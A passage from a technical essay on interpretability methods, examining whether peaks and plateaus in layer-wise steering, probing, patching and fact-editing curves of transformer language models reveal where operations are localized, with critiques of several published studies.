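The product peaks at 0.25, when $x = 0.5$. It is half that at $x = (1 \pm \sqrt{0.5})/2$, or about 0.15 and 0.85, so the curve stays above half its maximum over 70% of the network (layers 5 to 26 of the 32). Yet refinement is gradual by construction and no layer is special, because every layer adds the same amount of information and uses up the same amount of remaining computation.

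A hump this broad looks more like a plateau than a sharp peak, but steeper factors make it narrower. If both factors are raised to the power $n$, the width at half the maximum is $\sqrt{1-2^{-1/n}}$, which is 0.71 for $n=1$, 0.40 for $n=4$ and 0.26 for $n=10$. Unequal powers move the peak: $x^p(1-x)^q$ peaks at $p/(p+q)$, so $p=6$ and $q=2$ put it at 0.75. Thresholds have a more drastic effect. Suppose that the vector is useless until availability passes some level, and useless again once too few layers remain:

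$$S(x) = \max(0,\,x-a)\times\max(0,\,b-x)$$

With $a=0.4$ and $b=0.7$, the curve for the 32-layer model is zero up to layer 12, peaks at layer 17 and is back at zero by layer 22, a pattern many readers would call a stage.

The threshold around layer 13 marks a real boundary if it reflects an event in the network, such as a few layers writing the relevant information all at once. But that event lies at the edge of the hump, and the layers at the peak may play no part in the operation. If layers 12 to 14 write the emotion and layers 20 to 22 read it, steering works equally well anywhere from layer 15 to layer 19, even though none of those five layers writes or reads it. A threshold can also come from the score. If the researcher counts only how often the top-ranked word changes, a steadily growing effect doesn't show up in the score until it is large enough to change the ranking.

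The derivation applies to steering and stream patching at one position, but not to layer ablation. In the simple model every layer's addition is the same size, so the ablation curve would fall steadily from the first layer. The same network without stages would thus produce a hump under steering or patching but not under ablation.

### What later layers do to a shift

The factor $1-x$ is a crude stand-in for how the rest of the network responds. For a small vector $v_\ell$ added to the stream at layer $\ell$, calculus gives a better approximation:

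$$E_\ell \approx g^\top J_\ell\, v_\ell, \qquad J_\ell = \left(I + \frac{\partial u_{L-1}}{\partial h_{L-1}}\right)\cdots\left(I + \frac{\partial u_\ell}{\partial h_\ell}\right)$$

Here $g$ is the direction in the final state that raises the score fastest, and each bracket describes how one layer passes on the shift. The identity matrix $I$ is the skip connection, and the derivative describes how the layer's output changes in response to the shift. An early shift passes through more brackets than a late one. *AG-REPA* (2026), a study of audio-generating models, uses the same product to explain why early layers might have high leverage, but as motivation, not as proof that they always do.

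If each bracket enlarges the shift, the effect grows exponentially with the number of layers still to come. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) derives this growth and illustrates it with an image classifier, in which adding noise to a single layer reduced accuracy more when that layer was lower. The steering curve then becomes $x\,e^{c(1-x)}$, which peaks at $x = 1/c$. The peak is at mid-depth in a network that amplifies a shift about sevenfold from end to end ($c=2$), and a quarter of the way through in one that amplifies it 55-fold ($c=4$). For $c \le 1$, the curve rises to the last layer. The position of the peak therefore depends on the average behaviour of all the layers.

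But later layers can also undo a shift. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model at a single layer, near the depth where linear probes worked best. Probes at that layer detected the shift, but it disappeared within a few layers and the model's behaviour did not change. Steering a range of layers carried the shift through to the output. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) likewise suggests that steering earlier gives a model more computation to correct the perturbation. The remaining computation can therefore help or hurt a steering vector, depending on the case.

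An experiment in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) comes close to separating the two factors. A task vector makes a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without the usual examples in the prompt. Researchers usually extract the vector from the model's activations on prompts that do contain examples. Yang and colleagues instead trained a vector for each layer by gradient descent, so that it no longer depended on how well the model represented the task there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained vectors worked best in early layers and became less effective with depth, as one would expect if availability no longer mattered and only remaining computation did.

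The trained vectors also kept some effect in late layers, whereas extracted vectors lose most of their accuracy beyond a certain depth. Someone who saw only the curve for extracted vectors might have concluded that the model stops applying the task at that depth. But later layers can still use the trained vectors, though the model itself may never produce vectors like them.

### Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best

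The most explicit test of the two-factor idea comes from Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*. They studied three omni-modal models, which process text, audio and images in one residual stream, and asked whether the layer where a linear probe best recognizes an emotion is also the best layer for steering towards it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they measured the probing curve by training probes on audio or images and testing them on text. They measured the steering curve by injecting an emotion vector at each of the model's 28 layers in turn. Three emotions, two strengths, five random seeds and 20 prompts at each layer gave 16,800 generated texts, and a separate classifier estimated how likely each text was to express the target emotion.

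Steering had almost no effect in layers 0 to 5 and 25 to 27. Joy responded most at layer 18, where its probability rose by 0.194, anger at layer 17 (0.079) and sadness at layer 20 (0.040). For the emotions combined, at the higher of the two strengths, the peak was at layer 20. Wang and colleagues then repeated the measurements on the other two models:

| Model | Layers | Probing peak (depth) | Steering peak (depth) | Steering peak from their formula |
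|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 16 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 10 |

They conclude that different layers carry out reading and intervention, and that the zone where steering works is an "architectural invariant". The first conclusion has reasonable support, although the separation is less clean than the peaks suggest. They had decided in advance to accept it if the correlation between the two curves was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. The correlations were 0.45, 0.55 and 0.36, so only the distance criterion was met. In Qwen, the probe reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20 and its curve is nearly flat after that, so the seven-layer gap depends on which point of the flat part happens to be highest.

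The evidence for an invariant zone is weaker. Three peaks placed at random over a network's depth would fall within a band as narrow as 0.48 to 0.74 about one time in six. And we would expect the product of the two factors to give a shared mid-to-late peak anyway.

Their headline figure is a 26-fold gap between good and bad layers. It compares injecting joy at four layers together (10, 14, 18 and 22), which raised its probability by 0.549, with injecting it at layer 27 alone, which raised it by 0.021. Layer 18 alone raised it by 0.152 (95% interval −0.004 to 0.313), about seven times the effect at layer 27. The remaining factor of 3.6 comes from using four injections instead of one. Both ratios to layer 27 are also unstable because their denominator, 0.021, is so close to zero. The 28-layer sweep is better evidence that layer 18 has a larger effect than layer 27, because it used 100 texts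 per condition instead of 30 and doesn't depend on a ratio.

### Fitting the formula

To explain the steering peaks, Wang and colleagues propose

$$\text{steer}(L) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(L)-\theta)\times\max(0,\ L_{\max}-L-\tau)$$

where $\text{probe}(L)$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $L$, $\theta$ is the accuracy below which steering fails, and $\tau$ is the number of layers that must remain. This is the thresholded product from above, with probe accuracy as the measure of availability. They searched for the best $\theta$ and $\tau$ separately for each model. The predicted peak was exactly right for Qwen, one layer off for Phi-4 and nine layers off for MiniCPM.

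The two successes are weak evidence because the fit uses two free parameters per model to reproduce one number. If probe accuracy rose in a straight line from 0 to 1, the formula's peak would lie at depth $(1+\theta-\tau)/2$, with $\tau$ as a fraction of the network's depth, so changing either parameter could put the peak almost anywhere. A fairer test would fit $\theta$ and $\tau$ on two models and predict the third, or predict the whole curve instead of its highest point.

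The failure on MiniCPM is more informative because no choice of $\theta$ and $\tau$ can fix it. Probing peaks at layer 10 and steering peaks at layer 19. At any layer after the probing peak, probe accuracy is no higher than at the peak and fewer layers remain, so the product cannot be larger there. Wang and colleagues suggest a third factor, a model-specific zone that the representation must enter before steering has an effect. But a zone inferred from the steering curve does not help explain that curve.

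There are simpler explanations. A probe that has to work across audio, images and text may be a poor measure of the emotional information that matters for writing text. The steering peak may also be unreliable, since a curve has a highest point even when the model hardly responds to steering. Injecting joy at four layers of MiniCPM raised the probability of joy by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero.

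Wang and colleagues also inferred a sequence of stages in Qwen, in which steering works best at layer 19, the probe saturates at layer 20, and the model commits to a word at layer 23. They identified the last stage with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate state to see which words it already ranks highly. The target emotion's word typically entered the top 50 candidates at layer 23. This jump is abrupt, which suggests that something does change there. The order of the first two landmarks rests on a difference of one layer, and the steering peak moves between layers 18 and 20 depending on the steering strength.

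### Steering that works late

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found a very different curve. He worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a text model with 26 layers, and with prompts whose answer is a single token, such as "2 + 5 =" or "Paris is the capital of". The prompts covered five families, which were arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations and analogies. For each family he picked one answer and, at every layer, built a vector from the difference between the model's activations on prompts with that answer and on prompts with other answers. He then added the vector to the model's activations on the other prompts.

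At layer 13, the middle of the network, the vector raised the probability of the chosen answer by 0.000 in four families and by 0.006 in arithmetic. The gain was largest at layers 22 to 24 (depths of 0.88 to 0.96), where it ranged from 0.08 to 0.35. In a demonstration with whole sentences, steering towards "Paris" at layer 22 changed the completion of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France", while doing the same at layer 13 changed nothing. The curves for analogies and word transformations are less reliable than the others because their directions came from only three and four prompts with the chosen answer.

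Billa explains the late peaks with a profile of three measurements per layer, which he calls the Linear Accessibility Profile. The main one is the share of prompts on which the logit lens already gives the right answer. In Gemma, this share was zero up to layer 15 in every family and rose steeply between layers 18 and 24. Across layers, it correlated with the steering effect at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the family. Both increase with depth, which alone would produce some correlation, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for layer number.

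His second measurement uses a small trained network to adjust the state before applying the logit lens. This recovered the answers to sequence prompts as early as layer 1 and to arithmetic prompts from layer 11. The information was therefore present long before steering worked, but in a form that the output matrix could not use directly.

The third is the model's sensitivity to small random vectors, measured as the change in output per unit of vector length. Its pooled correlation with the steering effect was −0.71 across layers and families. For arithmetic, sensitivity to random vectors fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, while logit-lens accuracy rose from zero to 0.64. Billa takes high sensitivity as a sign that a layer's representation is unstable, so that steering there has unpredictable effects. The remaining-computation factor would also predict the fall, since an earlier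 disturbance has more layers in which to grow. Part of the fall may come from the growing norm of the stream, which makes a vector of the same length a smaller relative change. Whatever the cause, the same layers of the same model yield opposite curves for random and meaningful directions, so a layer's sensitivity depends on the direction tested.

According to Billa, a steering vector reaches the output mostly along the skip connections. The output matrix then converts the vector into logits that are added to the state's own, so the intervention works if the vector already points at the right token. In the notation above, $J_\ell$ is close to $I$ for late layers, and the effect reduces to $g^\top v_\ell$. This weakens Wang and colleagues' account of why steering fails at the end of Qwen, which is that the next word is already settled and an injection can no longer change it. A late vector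 can still change the word if it is long enough and points at the right words. Their joy vector at layer 27 probably did not point at any particular word, since joyful text can begin in many ways.

The two results may be compatible, because the experiments tested different effects. A vector for "Paris" has to make one token more likely, and it can do that directly from a late layer. A vector for joy has to change the tone of up to 80 tokens, and the model may need several more layers to choose suitable words. Yang and colleagues' work on task vectors supports this explanation. They found that later layers mainly rotated vectors injected early towards the output directions of the relevant answers, but mainly rescaled vectors injected late.

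The two-factor formula can accommodate Billa's arithmetic curve. Multiplying logit-lens accuracy by the number of layers left gives a peak at layer 22, one layer before the observed peak. Replacing logit-lens accuracy with the accuracy of an ordinary trained probe, which exceeded 93% at every layer, would move the predicted peak to the start of the network. The formula's prediction therefore depends almost entirely on what one counts as available information.

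### Probing curves and steering curves

Probing curves and steering curves measure different things, even when both are plotted by layer. A probe at layer 14 would score the same if every later layer were deleted, whereas the effect of steering there depends on how the later layers process the shift. A property written by one layer tends to remain readable in later layers, so probing curves often rise and then level off, and the exact position of their maximum means little.

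Probes can therefore be poor guides to where steering works. When Billa used a trained probe to choose the layer for sequence prompts, steering there gained 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing a layer for steering a model's personality traits. Choosing the layer where the two classes of activations were easiest to tell apart did worse than choosing at random in three of five models, and in one of those it left the model further from the target than no steering.

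Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, steered speech-recognition models to reduce errors for particular groups of speakers. They found that probe accuracy tracked steering benefit across layers in some cases but not others. For sex in the Whisper model, the two had a rank correlation of 0.004, with peaks at layers 9 and 23. For age in the HuBERT model, the correlation was 0.64, with peaks at layers 13 and 12. The benefits were small, below 0.7 percentage points of word error in every setting they re-tested, so the steering curves are noisy.

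They also found that a probe can respond to an intervention that doesn't improve transcription. In a third model, steering made the next layer's probe classify almost 100% of male speakers as female, up from 8%, while transcription got slightly worse.

### What the position of a peak supports

Different operations could have stages at different depths, so steering peaks could mark processing stages even if their positions vary between tasks. But the variation in practice is hard to fit to any order of operations. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports the best steering layer for four tasks in three models. In Qwen it was layer 10 for toxicity and layer 20 for refusal, and in Llama it was the reverse. Some of these layers were only the least bad, since steering towards or away from refusal at Qwen's best layer for refusal still pushed the wrong way in 71% of cases.

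In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected a vector into one of ten sentences given to Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model which one. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time when they injected at layer 2, and no better than chance beyond layer 8. The vectors had the same absolute length at every layer, which favours early layers, but early injection also leaves the model more layers in which to detect the vector and report it. So steering peaks occur near the start, middle or end of a network, depending on what the researcher injects and what the model then has to do with it.

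*But what is your honest answer?* (2025) found that steering a model towards honest answers worked best at layers 8 to 13, and that the model's internal states for honest and manipulative prompts diverged steeply between layers 8 and 15. The paper takes the overlap as a sign that steering works best where the model begins to distinguish the two. That may be so, but rising availability and shrinking remaining computation would produce the same overlap even if no particular layer drew the distinction. Gradual refinement and discrete stages both predict such a peak, so observing one is only weak evidence for either over the other.

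A researcher could measure the two factors separately by building a vector at each layer $i$, injecting it at each layer $j$, and tabulating the effects $E(i,j)$. An ordinary steering curve is the diagonal of this table. If the whole table is close to a product $A(i)\,R(j)$ of two smooth curves, those curves can explain the peak on the diagonal without a stage. If the table is not close to such a product, the encoding probably changes between layers, and the researcher has to find out where.

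A different experiment on the same model can also show whether a curve falls because of a specific event. In *Line of Sight* (2025), adding vectors at the image positions of a model that reads both images and text had less effect at deeper layers, with no hump in the middle. The decline alone could have occurred simply because fewer layers remained to process the change. But erasing the residual stream at all image positions after layer 12 had a negligible effect on the coherence of the model's text, which indicates that the later layers no longer depended on those positions.

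## What a sharp peak shows

Suppose the peak at layer 14 in the Eiffel Tower example is real, and doesn't come from noise, a five-layer window or two smooth factors multiplied together. To conclude that layer 14 retrieves the city, the kind of direct localization Broca attempted for speech, the researcher still has to make four assumptions. She has to assume that the peak holds for individual facts as well as for their average, that intervening at other layers would not have the same effect, that the peak stays at the same layer when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of the prompt, and that what layer 14 adds is the city itself. Researchers have tested most of these assumptions, with largely discouraging results.

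### Tracing facts and editing them

The best-known test grew out of ROME, an editing method that Meng and colleagues built after their averaged causal-tracing results peaked in the early-to-middle layers. ROME changes a fact by altering the weights of one MLP in that region, by default the one at layer 6 in GPT-J. It adds a small correction to the matrix that produces the MLP's output, so that the MLP writes a new vector into the stream when it processes the subject of the fact and behaves nearly as before on other inputs. Edits at layer 6 work very well, which seems to confirm that layer 6 stored the fact.

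Hase and colleagues noticed that this confirmation lacks a comparison. If layer 6 stores some facts and not others, editing layer 6 should work best for the facts with the largest tracing effects there. They sampled prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements to complete. GPT-J completed about a third of them correctly, which left 652 facts that it evidently knew. For each fact they ran causal tracing at every layer and applied ROME separately at nine of the 28 layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). An edit might try to make the model continue "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden" instead of "Spain". Their rewrite score is the gain in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

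$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

Individual facts' curves peak at different layers, and editing layers 4 to 9 also changes facts whose curves peak outside that range, which weakens the case for layer 6. The locations of the individual peaks are uncertain too. When Hase and colleagues reduced the tracing window from ten layers, many peaks moved towards the first and last layers. They attribute this mainly to windows extending past the ends of the network. A ten-layer window centred on layer 5 restores ten layers, but one centred on layer 1 can restore only five, so peaks that would otherwise fall earlier appear at layer 5.

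Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and its rewrite score there, so facts with a larger effect were, if anything, slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

### What the last layer contributes

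ROME's average rewrite score was above 0.96 at every tested layer except the last, layer 28. The choice among the other eight layers therefore made hardly any difference to the average score, although the 94.7% figure seems to imply that choosing the right layer matters a great deal.

The published error figures show how much layer 28 contributes. The regression on edit layer had a root-mean-square error of 0.073 and left 5.3% of the variance unexplained, so the total variance was about $0.073^2/0.053$, or 0.10. About 0.095 of that lay between layers. Eight averages between 0.96 and 1 can account for less than 0.0004 of it, and the rest must come from the gap $d$ between layer 28 and the others. With nine equally represented layers,

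$$\frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{8}{9}\,d^2 \approx 0.095$$

which makes $d$ about 0.98. The average score at layer 28 must therefore have been close to zero.

The architecture explains this failure. ROME makes the MLP write its new vector at the subject's last token, but the model predicts the next word from the last position in the prompt. Attention in a later layer has to carry the vector between the two positions, and layer 28 is the last layer. An edit at layer 25 works because three layers of attention follow it, so the 94.7% mostly reflects the lack of any layers after 28.

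This correction makes the result stronger evidence against localization, since ROME rewrote facts almost as reliably at layer 25 as at layer 6. But it also shows that rewrite scores were a poor test of whether tracing predicts editing success, because nearly every edit succeeded and the scores varied too little to predict. The tracing effect explained an additional 0.1 percentage points of the variance, but the choice of layer had left only 5.3 points to explain.

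Hase and colleagues also scored whether the new answer carried over to paraphrases of the prompt, a harder test that avoids this ceiling. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in this score, which left plenty for the tracing effect to explain, but adding it raised the figure only to 30.3%. Their overall score, which averages the rewrite score with scores for paraphrases and for sparing similar subjects, was somewhat negatively related to the tracing effect at most layers. The main conclusion therefore holds despite the problem with layer 28. Hase and colleagues got similar results with a second dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and when they localized facts by setting MLP outputs to zero.

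They also repeated the analysis on the facts with the sharpest curves, which come closest to the hypothetical peak at layer 14. They counted a curve as concentrated if at most three layers besides the highest reached half the peak's height. For the 74 facts that qualified, the tracing effect still added only 0.2 points to the explained variance. But this filter would narrowly exclude a fact that depended on one layer in the middle of the network, because five-layer windows widen a single layer's peak to about five equally high values. A better selection would use single-layer tracing.

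### Making the edit resemble the trace

Causal tracing starts from a noised prompt and tries to bring back the true answer, while ROME starts from a clean prompt and tries to produce a false one. Because of these differences, Hase and colleagues designed four variants of the editing problem that resemble tracing more closely. They tried each variant with four editing methods: ROME, a version of ROME that spreads its change over five layers (MEMIT), and fine-tuning of either one layer or five.

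| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added to explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original) | Make a false answer likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Bring back the answer that the model gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer still more likely | 1.1 points |
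| Fact Forcing | Produce the true answer even though noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

The relation between tracing and editing was strongest in Fact Forcing, when Hase and colleagues fine-tuned five adjacent layers. The choice of layers explained 63.4% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 66.6%. They consider this gain very small, and it is small for the purpose of choosing a layer. But it amounts to about 9% of the variance that the choice of layers left unexplained, roughly what a correlation of 0.3 within each layer would give. So tracing and editing are partly related here, though much less so with ROME and MEMIT.

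In the other variants, changing the target answer, or whether a probability was raised or lowered, made little difference, so Hase and colleagues conclude that the noised input must be responsible. If so, a tracing curve partly describes how the model recovers from noise in the subject, which may differ from how it recalls the fact on an ordinary prompt. Zhang and Nanda's comparison of noise with token replacement raised the same concern.

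### Different questions

Hase and colleagues think tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing is about where a model's representations carry factual information during a run, and editing is about where best to intervene to change the fact the model expresses. They suggest that edits succeed at so many layers because information accumulates gradually in the stream, so an edit at one layer can override what five or ten others have contributed. On this view, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. They did not test this hypothesis, and they noted that it is hard to square with the fact that swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages the model, since this implies that it ought to matter where information enters the stream.

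The distinction between the two questions seems right as far as editing is concerned. ROME adds a new vector to a running sum, so the layers that supplied "Spain" can keep supplying it while a stronger push towards "Sweden" outweighs them. Successful edits at layer 6 or layer 25 are therefore not evidence about whether layer 6 supplies the original fact. Fact Erasure sounds like a test of storage but has the same weakness, because an edited layer can make "Spain" less likely by promoting any other word. The experiment undermines the practice of confirming a location by editing it, but it doesn't show that the original location was wrong.

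But that distinction doesn't establish that the tracing curve shows where the model stores facts. The curve shows which clean MLP outputs restore the answer after noise disrupts it. An MLP output could do so by containing the city, or by identifying the subject well enough for a later layer to look up the city. Causal tracing gave a more useful result about position. Effects were large at the last token of the subject, and Meng and colleagues found that ROME works better when it targets that token than when it targets others. Hase and colleagues note that even this result rests on averages and hasn't been tested fact by fact.

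### Optimized edits at random heads

Hase and colleagues compared locations using an existing editing method, which may suit some locations better than others. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) argue that a location should be tested with the best possible intervention there. Their example is truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 32 layers of 32 attention heads each. Earlier researchers had trained a probe on each of the 1,024 heads to distinguish true from false answers, selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and steered the model towards truthful answers by adding a vector to those heads' outputs.

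At first, the 16 selected heads seemed unusually effective for steering. Wang and Veitch compared them with 16 random sets of 16 heads, with steering vectors built the same way. They scored the model's answers for truthfulness and informativeness and multiplied the two averages, so that a model could not score well by refusing to answer. The selected heads did far better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and steering at random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

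This comparison is flawed because the probes and the steering vectors come from the same activations. A head whose activations separate true from false answers poorly gets both a low probe score and a noisy steering vector. The random heads may have failed because the method gave them noisy vectors.

To remove this handicap, Wang and Veitch searched for the best vector at each location by training on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers. They used an objective designed for aligning models with preferences and restricted the correction to the chosen heads. At the 16 selected heads, the trained edit worked about as well as training the corresponding weights throughout the model. It often worked just as well at random sets of 16 heads. Sixteen heads chosen at random from 1,024 typically fall in about 13 different layers, so the heads did not need to be concentrated in a few layers either.

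They then tried 24 single heads drawn at random. Five were as effective as the full-model training, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. At that rate, about 200 of the model's heads would work as well, though a sample of 24 is consistent with roughly 90 to 400. Since several unrelated heads can each control truthfulness almost perfectly, controlling it through one head doesn't show that truthfulness is located there.

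The single-head result is somewhat less extreme than it sounds. Their correction at layer $\ell$ is

$$\langle a^\ell, o^\ell\rangle\, W^\ell b^\ell$$

where $o^\ell$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, $a^\ell$ and $b^\ell$ are trained vectors, and $W^\ell$ maps head outputs into the stream. Wang and Veitch restricted $b^\ell$ to the chosen head, but not $a^\ell$. The edit therefore writes through one head but sets its strength by reading the whole layer.

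An optimized edit can also show what a head can be trained to do without showing what it does in the unmodified model. Every head writes to the same stream, so a good enough search may find a way to push later layers towards truthful answers from almost any head. The selected heads did keep a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter more for what the model "knows" than for what it writes, but they don't regard this as rigorous evidence.

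A sharp peak in a steering curve may likewise show only that vectors built in one particular way work best at layer 14, since Yang and colleagues' trained task vectors gave a different curve from extracted ones.

### Whether peaks recur across models

If a peak marks an operation, it should reappear under conditions that leave the operation unchanged. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested this on up to 36 models from 14 families, using 11 tasks such as giving antonyms, capitals and translations. They replaced the state at one layer with a task vector. They also used function vectors, which they built by summing the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for the task. They tried every layer for each model and task.

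The best layer varied widely across models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. Even after a search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy achieved with five worked examples in only 52% of model-task combinations. Task vectors did so in 35%. Many task-vector curves were sharp, with a high peak and a low average over layers, but the peaks were at different depths.

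Part of this variation is probably noise. Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors on 50 words per task, so an accuracy near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07. They also used the same test to choose the best layer. But noise can't explain why some models failed at every layer.

They found a similar contrast in the number of heads. In GPT-J, a function vector built from just 2 of 448 heads came close to the best accuracy on country capitals. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, the vector had no effect until it included 128 of 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. The researchers who introduced function vectors had studied GPT-J extensively, and a reader who knew only that model would conclude that a few heads are enough for the task. Mistral's result could mean that its computation is more distributed, or that the ranking put less useful heads first. Da Silva and colleagues checked whether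 architecture or training stages could explain the differences between models but found no clear pattern.

Different models may perform the same operation at different depths, so a peak that moves from one model to another is compatible with localization in each of them. But such a shift means that results from one or two models cannot support a general claim such as "transformers retrieve capitals in the middle layers." Peaks that move within a single model are a bigger problem for localization.

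### Whether peaks survive rewording

Le and Le (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, tested whether the best layer for steering stays the same after small changes in wording. They steered five models towards personas such as conscientiousness, using vectors built in four ways. They chose the layer with LayerNavigator, which automatically scores each layer by how well examples of opposite behaviour separate and how consistently pairs of examples differ in the same direction. Then they altered the examples with programs that substitute synonyms, misspell words or replace masked words while trying to preserve the meaning, and chose the layer again.

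In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the chosen layer for one kind of religious-following vector moved by an average of 15 positions across the three programs. For the same kind of vector in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average shift was 20 positions, more than the maximum of 17 that Le and Le give in their abstract. In other settings the chosen layer hardly moved. Le and Le also compared the shapes of the curves using dynamic time warping, which measures how much one curve must be stretched to match another. Shape and peak changed independently. In one setting the chosen layer did not move, though the shape changed more than in almost any other setting. In another, the shape changed little but the chosen layer moved by seven positions.

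LayerNavigator's score measures the geometry of activations, so it is not a layer-sensitivity curve. But Le and Le also found the best layer by steering at every layer in turn. In Qwen3-14B, with one kind of vector for the self-improvement persona, the chosen layer was 1 position from the best layer on the original text and 21 positions from it on the altered text. The chosen layer moved by less than 2 positions on average. If both results refer to the same choices, the best layer must have moved by at least 18 positions.

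Such a large shift is hard to reconcile with a persona being located at one depth. But the shift is an extreme case, because the programs look for rewordings that make steering fail. When steering barely works at any layer, the curve is nearly flat and its highest point means little. Ordinary typos and paraphrases presumably move the peak less. A researcher who finds a peak at layer 14 can easily check this by rewording her prompts at random and seeing how often the peak stays within a layer or two.

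### Concentrated in Llama, spread out in Gemma?

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) contrasts model families using patching results. It covers 12 short tasks in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. Its function vectors are differences between average stream states with and without worked examples in the prompt. Nadaf extracted vectors from differently worded templates of each task, patched the stream layer by layer between a run with the wrong template's vector and a run with the right template's vector, and measured how much accuracy recovered.

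For the easier tasks, such as forming plurals and past tenses, the patch fully restored accuracy at particular layers in four or five of the six models. Recovery averaged 0.275 and 0.295 in the two Llama models but 0.101 in the instruction-tuned Gemma. Nadaf considers this consistent with the effect being concentrated at discrete layers in Llama and spread over many in Gemma.

The averages can't support this contrast, because he took them over all cases and all layers. A curve with full recovery at 3 of 10 layers and none elsewhere has the same mean, 0.3, as a curve with a recovery of 0.3 at every layer. If anything, the medians suggest the opposite. The median recovery was 0.067 in both Llama models but zero in both Gemma models, so at least half of the combinations of case and layer in each Gemma model showed no recovery. A weak effect spread over most of Gemma's layers would have given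 a small positive median. To tell a concentrated effect from a weak one, he would need the share of each curve's total recovery that comes from the few layers with the highest recovery.

It is also hard to tell from a peak's position where an operation happens. Recovery peaked at layers 12 to 18 in the base Llama model and at layers 24 to 32 in its instruction-tuned version, although both have the same architecture. Instruction tuning might move an operation that far, but it might also change how later layers respond to a patch. Nadaf adds that the patching peaks overlap substantially with the best layers for steering, but elsewhere he puts those layers at 2 to 8, which would not overlap with the patching peaks in any of the families.

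### When the step to an operation is sound

A peak can still be good evidence if the researcher measures it carefully. Suppose she replaces only what each layer adds, uses one set of prompts to choose the layer and another to measure the effect, and finds that most individual curves peak at layer 14 whatever the wording. She can then claim that on prompts of this kind, the model's answer depends more on what layer 14 adds than on what any other single layer adds. The peak is informative because gradual refinement alone would not give the ablation curve a narrow peak in the middle of the network. But the claim doesn't cover layers that can stand in for one another.

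The claim that layer 14 retrieves the city needs evidence about what information the layer adds. A researcher could replace what layer 14 adds on the Eiffel Tower prompt with what it adds on a prompt about the Colosseum. If the answer changes to "Rome", and the same swap doesn't affect completions about the tower's height or architect, layer 14's addition carries the city specifically. The researcher would still have to rule out that layer 14 only amplifies a city that layer 9 retrieved.

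Da Silva and colleagues' work shows why specificity matters. They used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Both probabilities stayed low through most of the network and began to rise sharply at the same layer. The rise reflects a real change at that layer, but the change can't be the selection of the true answer, because the probabilities of false answers rise there too. A researcher who had plotted only the correct answers could easily have concluded that it was.

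Inferring the operation from the effect is much safer for the name mover heads in GPT-2 small. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the heads' attention followed them, as expected if the heads copy whatever name they attend to. The evidence for copying therefore includes what the heads attend to as well as the size of their effect. It supports localizing the operation to particular heads, which a curve over layers could not have identified.

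## What a broad plateau shows

A plateau doesn't establish that all its layers share the work, though researchers often treat it as the opposite of a sharp peak. Consider an Eiffel Tower curve that stays level from about layer 5 to about layer 20. Averaging over prompts or sliding a wide window can turn narrow peaks into a plateau, but even if the researcher has ruled that out and the curve for this one prompt is flat, at least four arrangements inside the model could produce it. In one of them two layers do everything, and in another the layers form the strictest possible sequence of steps.

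### Storage

Suppose a researcher compares "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "The CN Tower is in the city of". At layer 5, attention at the word "Tower" reads from the word before it, and the layer writes the city into the residual stream at that position. No layer uses or changes this information until layer 20, when attention copies it to the final position, where the model predicts the next word.

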